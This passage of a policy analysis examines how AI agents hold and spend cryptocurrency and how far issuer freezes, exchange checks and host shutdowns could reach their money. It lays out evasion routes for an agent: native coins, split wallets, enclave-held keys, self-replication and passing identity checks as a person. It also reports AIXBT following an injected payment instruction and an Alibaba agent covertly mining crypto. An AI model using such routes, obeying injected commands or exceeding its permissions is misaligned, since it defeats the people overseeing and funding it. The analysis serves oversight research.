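- **Cloud servers.** Qu and colleagues mention "emerging" services that accept crypto but don't name any, so their evidence is thinnest for the cost that matters most.
- **Websites and tools.** A payment standard named x402 lets a website charge a program in stablecoins for each request.
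- **Human labour.** On a platform named RentaHuman, agents can hire people for physical tasks.

A seller can accept crypto and still ask for a name. Qu and colleagues sort sellers by how they take payment, not by whether they check identity, so their list probably overstates what an unidentified agent could buy. They recognise accounts that require identification as an obstacle. An agent also depends on its host, which can switch it off however much money it has. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could survive shutdowns if it started new copies of itself faster than hosts removed them. An identity check on each new hosting account would slow this copying, so cloud companies may be a better place for such checks than exchanges.

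An agent can cost little to run. Qu and colleagues cite a model maker's figure of about one dollar an hour, or less than $9,000 a year, which is below the amount that would have triggered a single report under the 2020 American proposal.

AI agents used to have difficulty earning money. In the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, the best agents once completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. Agents have since become much better at such work, so they can now more easily earn crypto without someone buying it for them at an exchange.

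The off-ramp can still affect an agent's spending. A cloud company has to pay for electricity and wages, usually in ordinary money, so it will convert much of the crypto it takes. Its exchange will screen those coins. If they came from a known theft, the exchange may hold them and ask questions, so the company has a reason to refuse them. An agent with stolen ether may therefore have trouble finding sellers, but one with honest earnings won't, even if nobody knows who runs it.

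### Using a person's or company's account

An agent can use an exchange lawfully today if a person or company opens the account and gives the agent permission to trade or make payments. Some exchanges sell products for this purpose. The exchange runs its usual identity checks on the account holder, who is responsible for what the agent does.

The agent can't be the customer itself. The EU transfer regulation requires either an address, an official document number and a customer number, or a date and place of birth, and a program has no such document or birthplace. A company can hold the account instead, but the exchange will want to know who is behind the company. The exchange can freeze the agent's money while it is in the account. Once the agent withdraws it to its own wallet, the exchange has a record of the address but no control over the coins.

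A program could also try to pass the check by posing as a person. In RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass KYC checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026. FATF now wants supervisors to consider how well crypto firms guard against deepfakes and synthetic identities. It cites thefts in which criminals used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to win their victims' trust. Those criminals were deceiving job applicants or employers, not exchanges, but some exchanges also verify new customers by video.

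## Who holds an AI agent's keys, and what agents hold

Coinbase, Circle and the TON blockchain all offer wallets for AI agents in which a company or a human owner can cut the agent off. An agent can also keep a private key in its own files, or in a sealed enclave where no person can read it. Nobody seems to have published a figure for what agents hold in total. Circle claims that its USDC settles 98.8% of agent payments, but that figure measures spending, not holdings. A study of such payments on their main chain also found that more than half of the value was fictitious.

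### An account at an exchange

Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents in June 2026. The user connects an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and sets spending limits (Riley 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). The agent can trade crypto and derivatives, either from the main account balance or from an isolated portfolio where it can't see the user's other holdings. Coinbase said more exact rules, such as a maximum trade size, would follow soon.

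The account is custodial, so the agent never has a private key, and Coinbase can refuse any payment, even one in bitcoin or ether. The user can presumably disconnect the agent at any time. If the user dies, the agent might keep trading within its limits until somebody tells Coinbase, but the heirs can then claim the balance from the company.

### A key that needs two parties

The key to a Circle Agent Wallet consists of two shares, and every payment needs both. Multi-party computation lets the holders of the shares produce a signature together without revealing their shares to each other. The agent sees neither share and sends its instructions through a command-line program.

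According to Circle's developer guide, the user keeps custody and Circle can't move money without the user's authorisation. The user can set daily or monthly limits in USDC and list which addresses the agent may or may not pay. Circle screens every transfer for sanctions before it reaches the blockchain.

The two-share key also lets Circle block transfers out of these wallets, because it can decline to take part in a signature. This matters most for native coins such as ether, which the wallets can also hold but Circle cannot freeze on the chain.

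Circle checks payments more closely than it checks agents. At launch, it called the wallets "permissionless" and said that agents could sign up and use them immediately. In the small print of *The full-stack platform for the agentic economy*, Circle adds that it does not verify or monitor any agent's identity, and that unknown people may control an agent. Circle may therefore know that a payment isn't going to a sanctioned address, but not who is behind the agent sending it.

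The guide has no procedure for an owner who disappears. The agent could presumably keep spending up to its limits, since nobody would lower them. If the owner's share of the key is also lost, Circle's share alone can't release the remaining funds.

Coinbase has a separate product named Agentic Wallets. Dune, a blockchain data company, says it lets agents "custody USDC" and trade on Base, a chain that Coinbase runs. It is unclear from that description whether Coinbase can veto payments from these wallets.

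### A contract the owner can overrule

On TON, a chain with close ties to the messaging app Telegram, the agent's wallet is a smart contract with two keys attached to it. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* sets out the steps:

1. The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key in a file on its own machine.
2. The owner creates the contract from an ordinary TON wallet, entering the agent's public key and the owner's address.
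3. The contract checks that the request really came from that address. Otherwise it stays inactive, so nobody can create agent wallets in a stranger's name.
4. The agent learns the contract's address and can start to sign payments.

The owner can withdraw the money at any time, give the agent a new key, or shut the agent out by setting its key to zero. None of this requires the agent's cooperation or a company's approval. The agent has no access to the owner's main wallet.

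While its key is active, though, the agent fully controls the money in its wallet. It could send everything to a new address whose key the owner has never seen, and revoking the agent's key would not bring the money back. Circle's limits and address lists are meant to prevent this. TON instead advises owners to put in only what they can afford to risk. It also warns that nobody has audited the contracts yet and advises people to experiment on the test network.

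TON doesn't describe any screening of payments. It also doesn't mention an expiry date for the agent's key, so if the owner dies or loses their own key, the agent can keep spending and nobody can revoke the agent's key.

### A key in the agent's own files

In the simplest arrangement, the agent can read the private key. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, works this way. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, uses it as an example of a design in which the language model "directly controls private keys or has delegated signing authority". Marino and Juels list several other toolkits that let agents manage wallets, including Coinbase's AgentKit, and add that an agent could write its own tools with common programming libraries.

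A plain key can't be revoked, because the chain accepts any valid signature made with it. This usually hardly limits the owner, who set up the computer and can read the key file and move the coins to another address. It becomes a problem if the agent makes a new key and copies it to a machine the owner doesn't control. Deleting the only copy of a key stops the payments, but then no one can move the money.

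No company screens the agent's outgoing payments, although the recipient may check where they came from. If the owner disappears, the agent can keep operating as long as someone pays for its computer, which it may be able to do itself.

The type of wallet doesn't determine how freely an agent makes decisions. Mao and colleagues grade agents from level 0, for those that only give advice, to level 3, for those that manage money without anyone approving individual payments. A level 3 agent could use a Coinbase account, which the company can suspend immediately.

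### A key that no person can extract

A sealed enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting anyone, including the machine's owner, see inside. An agent running there can create a private key and use it without the key leaving the enclave. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), nobody can then extract the key or sign in the agent's place, not even the person who launched the agent.

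Marino and Juels give the example of Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 on a chain that uses such hardware. Its agents run on language models, have their own wallets and social media accounts, and issue tokens to pay their running costs. They also "breed" successor agents, only some of which survive in the market. Marino and Juels also mention a similar project by the agent software maker ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis.

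An agent in an enclave may still take orders from an owner. Hu and Fangting describe a typical owner who holds separate "owner keys", sets the agent's goal and collects the profit. If the owner dies or loses those keys, the agent keeps running until it can no longer pay its costs. Anyone who sends it money can then revive it, even decades later.

The host of such an agent can still switch it off, so Hu and Fangting overstate when they write that no one can shut it down. If the agent exists only on that host's machine, it stops and its coins can't be moved, but if the network keeps encrypted copies, it could restart elsewhere. Hu and Fangting do acknowledge that outsiders can restrict such an agent, for example when a stablecoin issuer freezes its tokens.

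Much of the paper is deliberate fiction. It presents an invented Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. It then describes how an agent could get around the standard by hiring people to pass the identity checks for an owner who doesn't exist.

| Design | Who can cut the agent off | Who screens payments | If the owner vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
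| Exchange account (Coinbase for Agents) | The exchange and the user | The exchange | The exchange still has the coins and can close the account |
| Key in two shares (Circle Agent Wallets) | Circle and the user | Circle, against sanctions | The agent probably continues within its limits; Circle can block it but not move the money |
| Revocable contract (TON) | The owner | Nobody | The agent keeps full control of its balance |
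| Plain key (OpenClaw) | Nobody can revoke the key; whoever has a copy can empty the address | Nobody | The agent continues while somebody pays for its computer |
| Key in an enclave (Spore.fun) | Whoever runs the machines; the owner, if the program allows it | Nobody | The agent continues until it runs out of money |

### How an x402 payment works

Most data on agents' money come from x402, the pay-per-request standard, which Coinbase and Cloudflare launched in May 2025. The designers of the web reserved the code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but card fees made very small payments uneconomic, as Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains. An x402 payment takes five steps:

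1. The agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a piece of data.
2. The site answers with the code 402 and its price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in USDC.
4. A company called a facilitator sends the authorisation to the chain and pays the network fee.
5. The site delivers what the agent asked for.

The agent doesn't need ether for fees, so a new address holding only USDC can start paying at once. The facilitator never has the agent's key, but it can refuse to pass on a payment. One facilitator handled 64% of x402 payments on Base, the standard's main chain, in the nine months to June 2026.

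### Where the 98.8% comes from

*AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026), a September article on the financial site 24/7 Wall St., took the 98.8% figure from Circle's press material, the earliest source found. The closest figure from a named study is 98.6%, which Circle's *Beyond agentic payments* (2026) credits to Keyrock, a crypto trading firm. Keyrock's report, Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, counts 176 million payments totaling over $73 million. Keyrock produced the report with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which all have their own agent payment systems.

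Several similar figures are in use, but they don't all measure the same thing. PYMNTS's *Circle Wants AI Payments to Create an Entirely New Stablecoin Market* and Forkast report two of them from company results for the second quarter of 2026.

| USDC's share | Share of what | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | Agent-initiated transactions | Circle, citing Keyrock |
| 98.8% | Agent-driven transaction volume | Circle, in press material |
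| Over 99% | Agent commerce on blockchains | Coinbase |
| 99.3% | Payment volume over x402 | Circle |
| 99.8% | Value of x402 transactions | Circle |

Everyone in the last column has a stake in the answer, since Circle issues USDC and Coinbase created x402. The figures are still believable for x402 itself, because on Base the standard's original method uses a function for transfers by signed authorisation, which USDC has and ether doesn't. According to Dune, x402 only later added support for a wider range of Ethereum tokens.

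An independent check would need data on payments in other tokens. Dune's public dataset *Agentic payments* includes some of these, but not payments in SOL, Solana's native coin. It identifies x402 payments by the facilitators that send them. Neither this dataset nor the x402 figures include ether that an agent sends straight from its own wallet. The 98.8% is therefore best read as USDC's share of payments made through a few agent payment standards, which were built mainly for stablecoins.

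### How much of the trade is real

The totals for agent payments differ by a factor of about five, mostly because some counts leave out artificial activity:

| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, x402 | To late April 2026 | 165 million | About $50 million | 30 cents |
| Visa and the data firm Artemis, x402 without wash and test activity | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
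| Keyrock, agent payments | One year | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, x402 on Base | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, x402 on Solana | Same | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |

Daodu and Visa both say the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but their own totals work out to averages of 30 and 14 cents, respectively.

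Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed of these counts in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examining every x402 payment they could identify on Base. Honest agents also show the usual signs of fake trading, such as identical amounts paid at regular intervals, so the researchers instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone other than the payer. They traced where the paying wallets got their money, grouped wallets that shared a funder, and sorted the payments into three classes.

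| Class | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group they found | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all the self-payments came from three wallets, which paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within two seconds of each other. A service named lnpay accounts for another 31.6 million payments. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets repeatedly paid lnpay's collecting address. Of the $415,765 that address received, 98% went back to the funder.

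Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators, not agents, pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled about $356,000. Operators have a reason to inflate the number because public rankings list services by it. Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, although some of the big operators were also winding down that month.

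The study estimates genuine trade between independent parties at $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue from a payer with no known link to it. It is probably much too low, since it leaves out every seller outside the catalogue. The upper figure includes everything that Ling and colleagues couldn't prove fictitious, so it is almost certainly too high.

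Other evidence narrows this range a little. The unattributed payments come to about $46,000 a day on Base. Visa's cleaned-up total, which covers several chains, averages roughly $43,000 a day. Circle's July article cites a March CoinDesk estimate of $28,000 a day, much of it from testing. Real trade until mid-2026 was therefore probably worth tens of thousands of dollars a day at most. The title of Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) was a fair description of the market in March.

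It may have grown a lot since then. Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402* reports $3.3 million of payments on Solana in one week of August, more than a third of what Ling and colleagues counted there in 280 days. The jump came after Ramp, which manages business spending, decided to give more than 70,000 business customers access to x402 wallets. Nobody seems to have checked how much of this was trade between independent parties.

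The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival standard from Stripe and Tempo, is far smaller. It had handled about $240,000 in total by 17 July 2026, according to Circle.

### Payments are not holdings

None of these figures measures how much crypto agents hold. The payment total counts the same dollar each time it is spent and leaves out any crypto that an agent keeps without spending.

Agents may also hold different kinds of assets from the ones they spend. An agent might keep its savings in bitcoin and buy a little USDC whenever it has a bill to pay. All its x402 payments would then be in USDC, even though USDC made up almost none of its wealth. The 98.8% figure therefore doesn't show that Circle could freeze 98.8% of what agents own.

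Agents' holdings are difficult to measure directly because nothing on the ledger marks an address as an agent's. An analyst could add up the balances of the 491,587 addresses that made x402 payments on Base, but many of them belong to fleets like lnpay's. Starting instead from Base's public register of agents, which had about 21,000 entries by Dune's count, would miss any agent that hasn't registered. Circle and Coinbase could add up the balances in their own agent wallets, but they don't appear to have published a total.

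At the low end of agents' holdings, wallets in the lnpay fleet started with $40 or $50 of USDC. Marino and Juels describe four incidents involving much larger sums.

Somebody gave an AI agent called Truth Terminal a wallet containing GOAT, a meme token (one with no purpose beyond its popularity). The agent promoted the token online until its holding was worth more than $1 million. The agent probably couldn't have sold its tokens for that much, because a large sale would have pushed the price down. Marino and Juels don't say who legally owned the tokens or who had the private key. A program ordinarily can't own property, so the tokens most likely belonged legally to whoever ran the agent, but that person could spend them only with access to the key.

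**AIXBT.** An attacker slipped this agent an instruction to send about $100,000 of ether, and the agent carried it out. This is called command injection, and the attacker didn't need the private key to do it. A spending limit enforced outside the agent could have blocked or reduced the payment. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it after it was sent.

**Lobstar Wilde**, an OpenClaw agent, tried to tip someone $100 in SOL but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels write that the mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%, which can't be right because all SOL together is worth tens of billions of dollars. The tokens probably belonged to a much smaller currency, and if so, the recipient could not have sold them for $450,000.

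**Alibaba's research agent.** Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine crypto without being told to. Mining pays in newly issued native coins, so an agent can fund an empty wallet without a customer, an exchange or a deposit from its owner. Marino and Juels don't say how much the agent mined or who held the key to the address that received the coins.

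These incidents became known because something unusual happened, so they are weak evidence about a typical agent. But they show that a few large holdings could outweigh thousands of small ones. It would take 9,000 wallets with $50 of USDC each to match what Lobstar Wilde sent away by mistake. Even if most agent wallets hold mainly USDC, most of the dollar value agents hold could be in ether and meme tokens. The x402 figures also leave out transfers like those from AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde.

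### How common each design is

Nobody has counted how many agent wallets use each method of storing keys. The ledger shows that a signature is valid, but generally not whether the signing key was kept in a file, split into two shares or held in an enclave. The number of agents is also uncertain. Coinbase reported 69,000 active agents on x402 by late April 2026, but Ling and colleagues found that three operators accounted for 65% of all x402 payments on Base.

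Wallets that involve a company are probably common among businesses, since Coinbase, Circle and Ramp all offer them to large existing customer bases, but none of the three seems to have published how many agents actually pay from them. Plain keys are probably common among hobbyists and independent developers, because OpenClaw and similar toolkits are free and need no company's approval.

The other two designs look rare. TON's contracts are still an unaudited preview, though they will be the easiest to count because they all belong to one public collection. The evidence for keys in enclaves is a few projects, such as Spore.fun and the one on Oasis. Marino and Juels mention at least one company building agents for financial services on Oasis.

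## How much of an agent's holdings the levers could reach

If an AI agent held its own private key and kept 60% of its money in USDC and 40% in ether, Circle could freeze about 35% of the total, provided somebody identified the agent's address and Circle acted within a week. If the chance of anyone identifying the address were only one in ten, and Circle took more than six months, the expected share would be 0.7%. If the agent held only native coins such as ether, no issuer could freeze any of its money.

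These figures come from a simple formula whose inputs are partly measured and partly assumed, so they are illustrations and not forecasts.

### The formula

Issuer reach is the share of an agent's money that stablecoin issuers could be expected to freeze:

issuer reach = sum over all assets of s × f × p × (1 − e)

- s is the asset's share of the agent's money.
- f is 1 if an issuer can freeze the asset and 0 if not.
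- p is the chance that somebody identifies the address and has a legal ground for freezing it.
- e is the escape share, the part that leaves before the freeze.

Only the escape share has been measured, and only for USDT. Bitquery found that Ethereum addresses frozen within a week of their first payment had already sent out 41.0% of all the USDT they ever received. For addresses frozen after more than 180 days, the share was 88.3%. Because these are shares of everything an address received, the formula also measures reach as a share of everything the agent received. On the day of the freeze, the issuer catches whatever amount of its token is still at the address.

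The examples below use these USDT figures for USDC, because nobody has published an escape share for USDC. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which studied Ethereum freezes up to August 2025, provides data for a rough check. The 123 USDC addresses in its filtered sample held $108 million when Circle froze them. The larger outflows from those addresses before the freezes total $119 million, which gives an escape share of about 52%. The same calculation gives 73% for USDT. USDC therefore doesn't seem to escape more easily than USDT, although 123 addresses is a small sample.

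### Three agents

The first agent holds only USDC, in a wallet from a provider that must co-sign every payment. The second, described above, has its own key and holds USDC and ether. The third has a key in a sealed enclave and holds only bitcoin and ether.

| Agent | Certain identification, freeze within a week | Certain identification, freeze after six months | 10% chance, within a week | 10% chance, after six months |
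|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC only | 59% | 12% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 60% USDC, 40% ether | 35% | 7% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Native coins only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the second agent, the 35% is 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 0.59. The ether adds nothing, because its f is zero.

The table understates how exposed the first agent is, because the provider can also suspend it. Suppose the issuer has a 10% chance of learning about a problem from outside, and the provider, which sees every payment, has a 50% chance of noticing it. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, which raises reach within a week from 5.9% to 32%. The 50% is a guess, but a provider that watches the wallet probably does better than an issuer waiting for a complaint. With a Circle Agent Wallet, the provider and the issuer are the same company.

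A daily spending limit also helps for a while. If the agent has $10,000 and may spend $500 a day, at most $3,500 (an escape share of 35%) can leave in the first week. After 20 days the limit makes no difference, because the agent could have spent everything by then.

No issuer can freeze the third agent's coins, however quickly somebody finds the address. An exchange could hold back any coins the agent tried to convert there, but if the agent converted only a tenth of its money, the exchange could not reach the rest. Blocking the coins at the chain level is not feasible in practice for bitcoin or for ether on Ethereum, but it is for ether on Arbitrum.

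An agent can keep running even after most of its money is frozen. If the second agent has $10,000 and Circle freezes all $6,000 of its USDC on the first day, the agent still has $4,000 of ether. That would last more than five months at the running cost Qu and colleagues cite, about a dollar an hour.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time for the second agent, starting from a 10% chance of identification and a freeze within a week.

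| Change | Issuer reach |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Identification is certain | 35% |
| Chance of identification is 1% | 0.35% |
| The freeze comes after six months | 0.7% |
| No money leaves before the freeze | 6% |
| Escape share as for USDT on Tron, within a week | 1.7% |
| All the money is in USDC | 5.9% |
| Only 5% of the money is in USDC | 0.3% |

Because the formula multiplies the chance of identification, the freezable share of the money and the share still there at the freeze, halving any one of them halves the result. The chance of identification matters most for an agent that holds freezable money, because it could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to close to one. The asset mix matters most for an agent that wants to avoid a freeze, because the agent can choose it and can bring the result to zero by holding nothing freezable.

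The third factor is speed. Waiting six months cuts reach to a fifth, but part of that drop is ordinary spending, which also counts as escape. The table includes a case with no losses because the median frozen Ethereum address had lost nothing.

The share of an agent's holdings that the levers could reach can also change when the agent does nothing. Ling and colleagues report that ether's price ranged from $1,736 to $4,349 over their 280-day study. If ether fell from the top of that range to the bottom, USDC would rise from 60% of the second agent's holdings to 79%. The share Circle could reach, if identification within a week were certain, would rise from 35% to 47%.

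The formula also treats the chance of identification and the escape share as independent, which they probably aren't. The addresses that Tether froze within a week were presumably easy to find. An address that is hard to find is likely to have both a low chance of identification and a long delay, so the realistic cases lie closer to 0.7% than to 35%.

Splitting money among several wallets doesn't change the average share an issuer could freeze, but it makes a complete freeze much less likely. If an agent has ten equal wallets, each with an independent 10% chance of being identified, there is a 35% chance that the issuer finds none of them and almost no chance that it finds them all. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself: a separate wallet for each copy, one shared wallet, or a private wallet for each copy that pays a kind of tax to the developer.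 They expect the shared and taxed wallets to appear first because those arrangements make money for the developer. A shared wallet would give an issuer a single address to freeze.

### Telling an agent's address from a person's

A freeze for theft requires knowing only that an address is involved in a crime, not whether an AI agent controls it. Tracing stolen USDC to an address works the same way whether a person or a program has the key. *StableAML* (2026), a machine-learning paper, describes a labelled dataset of stablecoin flows for detecting launderers' wallets by their behaviour. An agent that stole funds would be about as easy to find as a human thief who behaved in the same way.

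A rule that applied only to agents would require knowing which payments agents control, but Ling and colleagues point out that nothing on the ledger shows who controls a payment. The usual signs of a bot don't help either, because many wallets that serve people are also automated. One company may fund thousands of customers' agents from a single account, which looks much like one operator running many fake buyers.

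The time of day is more informative. Ling and colleagues scored each busy payer on how much its payments bunch together in part of the day, with zero meaning they are spread evenly around the clock. Payers of openly advertised services had a median score of 0.79, presumably because people ask their agents to do things while awake. Wallets in groups that mostly paid each other had a median of 0.12. A randomly chosen payer from the first group scores higher than one from the second 78% of the time.

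An agent with no person behind it would probably be equally active at all hours, but so would a simple script. Such agents are also likely to be rare, so even a fairly good test would be useless as grounds for a freeze. Suppose 100 of 100,000 wallets belong to independent agents, and a test correctly flags 80 of them but also flags a fifth of the other wallets. It would flag 20,060 wallets in total, 99.6% of them wrongly.

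Agents that do business openly are easier to find, since they have to tell customers where to pay. Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services listed 25,163 offers on Base in June 2026, and Ling and colleagues traced them to 811 receiving addresses. The catalogue doesn't show whether a seller is a person, a company or an agent, and a seller may keep its money at a different address from the one where it gets paid.

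Public registers of agents have the same weakness. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) examined 20,922 registered agent identities that publish tools for other programs to use and found only 605 linked wallets, of which 445 were active. The register therefore leads to few addresses that anyone could freeze. This doesn't mean that 97% of the agents have no money, since one wallet can serve many identities.

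### The legal ground for a freeze

Issuers often freeze addresses without any public legal basis. Wu and colleagues tried to explain 2,113 freezes of USDT and USDC on Ethereum:

| Public explanation for the freeze | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On OFAC's sanctions list | 41 | 2% |
| In American court records | 139 | 7% |
| Behaviour typical of phishing | 461 | 22% |
| None found | 1,472 | 70% |

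Some of the last group may be based on sealed warrants or requests from foreign police, which the researchers couldn't see. But in practice an issuer's own terms, such as Tether's right to freeze when it "deems it prudent", may be sufficient grounds.

A government order needs more, although the definition of a lawful order in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27*, the GENIUS Act, doesn't require it to name an owner or accuse anyone. A court could therefore order Circle to freeze an address whose holder nobody has identified. The agency asking for the order still needs some other law that entitles it to the money, and whether there is one depends on where the money came from:

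| Source of the agent's money | Likely ground for a government order |
|---|---|
| A person stole it | Seizure or forfeiture as proceeds of crime |
| It belongs to somebody on the sanctions list | Sanctions law |
| The agent committed a fraud that no person planned | Unclear |
| The agent earned it honestly and has no owner | None apparent |

Forfeiture is uncertain when no person had the intent that fraud requires. Hu and Fangting discuss a legal analysis of an agent that plans a crime and hires people who each know only a small part of it. The workers know too little to be guilty, and the law doesn't attribute criminal intent to a program, so prosecutors might struggle to prove the crime on which a forfeiture depends. Victims could still sue for their own money, since a claim to recover property doesn't generally require anyone to be guilty of a crime. But the GENIUS Act's definition of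 a lawful order covers only orders under federal law, so a victim who wins under state law may have to rely on the issuer to comply voluntarily.

Even sanctions may not reach money an agent earned honestly. *Van Loon* wouldn't protect the money, but an agent with nobody behind it may not be a "person" whom OFAC can list. Hu and Fangting mention *bona vacantia*, the rule that ownerless property goes to the state. The state might one day claim the money on that ground, though no court appears to have applied the rule to an agent's wallet.

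So p can be low for a thief's agent because it tries to stay hidden, even though the authorities have clear legal grounds to act. It can also be low for an honest agent that advertises its services, because nobody has a reason to freeze its money, even though it may be easy to find.

The US Treasury's planned rules under the GENIUS Act would change this only a little. They distinguish between an issuer's direct customers, who buy tokens from it or redeem them, and everyone who holds the tokens afterwards. The Treasury's April 2026 proposal, FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program*, would require issuers to carry out lawful orders against both groups. These orders would include seizure warrants, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell (2026)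 notes that the agencies describe the duty to block transactions as applying mainly to sanctions.

Issuers would have to identify only their direct customers. In June the Treasury and the banking regulators proposed detailed rules for these checks and took comments until 21 August (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). They considered making issuers check every holder but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). An agent that receives USDC from a customer and spends it with a supplier would never become Circle's customer, so Circle could freeze the agent's USDC without knowing whose it was.

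### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

Marino and Juels argue that crypto creates new kinds of harm by removing the controls governments have over money in banks. They say nobody can stop a harmful agent's payments or tell who is making them, and smart contracts let the agent hire accomplices who don't trust it. In their example, an agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which could keep taking victims' money even after someone switched the agent off.

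How far this argument holds depends on what the victims pay with. An immutable contract would indeed be very hard to stop if they pay in ether, but if they pay in USDC, Circle can freeze the contract's address, as it did with Tornado Cash's USDC pools. The argument therefore applies to the agent that holds only native coins, to 40% of the money of the agent with a mix, and hardly at all to the agent that uses a provider's wallet. In a section on opposing views, Marino and Juels concede that issuers' freezes and exchanges' checks make the harms milder, and several of their proposed defences rely on these measures. Their claim about anonymity, for which they quote the saying "on the blockchain, no one knows you're a refrigerator", is better supported, because the usual bot tests fail.

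Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They separate three abilities that people tend to confuse: deciding well for itself, resisting being shut down by others, and paying without anyone's approval. A wallet provides only the last, which they call automation, and banks' systems can provide it too. Whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch it off.

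The two papers share an author, Ari Juels, and the survey by Allen and colleagues also names "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto.

The survey is right about most of today's agents. If the only copy of the key is on the agent's machine, switching that machine off stops all the agent's money from moving, including bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The host could therefore reach up to 100% of the holdings of an agent with a sealed key. But somebody has to find the machine first, and the ledger doesn't show which server controls an address. A shutdown also doesn't return anything to a victim, and it fails if the agent has a copy of itself and its key elsewhere.

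Qu and colleagues set out what an agent would need to get past this. It would have to work without supervision, pay its own way, survive the loss of any one machine and adapt when conditions change. They arrange these abilities in four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools on accounts and machines that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor withdraws access |
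| 2 | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | The host switches it off, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Start new copies faster than hosts remove them | Changes in rules or markets to which it can't adapt |
| 4 | Revise its own strategies and code as well | No single party |

Financial levers matter most at level 2, because an agent that pays for its own computing stops running when it can't pay. At level 1, the sponsor can give the agent more money or switch it off. At level 3, freezing one copy's funds may leave other copies with money.

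When Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026, there was little evidence that agents could even reach level 2. They cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would barely cover the $168 cost of running the model at a dollar an hour. They also cite an early Remote Labor Index score of 2.5%, which is now out of date. But the index measures whether an agent's work is good enough, not whether the agent makes a profit, and they knew of no comprehensive test of both revenue and costs.

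The evidence for level 3 is weaker still. Qu and colleagues regard Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as only partly independent, and say that most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually meme tokens. They argue that hosts and governments can make independent agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely. That is probably true, but the number of agents still matters a good deal for these levers, because investigators could follow ten addresses by hand but not ten million.

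### What avoiding freezable money costs an agent

An agent that holds only ether is exposed to its price swings. Suppose it buys enough ether at $4,349 to cover a year's running costs at a dollar an hour. If the price then falls to $1,736, the ether will last only 146 days. The price could also rise, but the extra money would matter less than the risk of running out, which would end a self-funding agent. To be equally safe, the agent would need a larger reserve than if it held stablecoins.

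An agent that held ether instead of stablecoins would have fewer places to spend it, because most sellers who charge agents through x402 take USDC. The agent could convert some ether to USDC each time it had a bill to pay, which would incur a fee but expose only a small balance to a freeze. This seems to be the cheapest way to limit how much an issuer can freeze, and people can do the same.

A stablecoin that nobody can freeze, such as DAI or BOLD, would avoid the price risk. But Wu and colleagues put USDT and USDC together at over 80% of the value of all stablecoins, which leaves less than a fifth for all others, freezable or not. An agent that held DAI or BOLD would often have to convert it before paying.

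The costs of avoiding USDC are modest, and an agent with a few thousand dollars could bear them. They mainly deter agents that have no particular reason to fear a freeze, which will hold USDC because it is convenient. Issuers' power to freeze funds therefore reaches careless and honest agents better than ones that plan to break the law.

### What wider freezing would cost people

Issuers could reach more agents by freezing on weaker evidence, but most suspicious-looking addresses belong to people or companies. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 addresses that paid over x402 on Base. If issuers relied on a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those addresses, they would freeze about 4,900 by mistake, more than the total Tether froze in 2025. Holders whose funds were wrongly frozen on Ethereum have typically waited more than a year for release, and someone would have to review the extra appeals.

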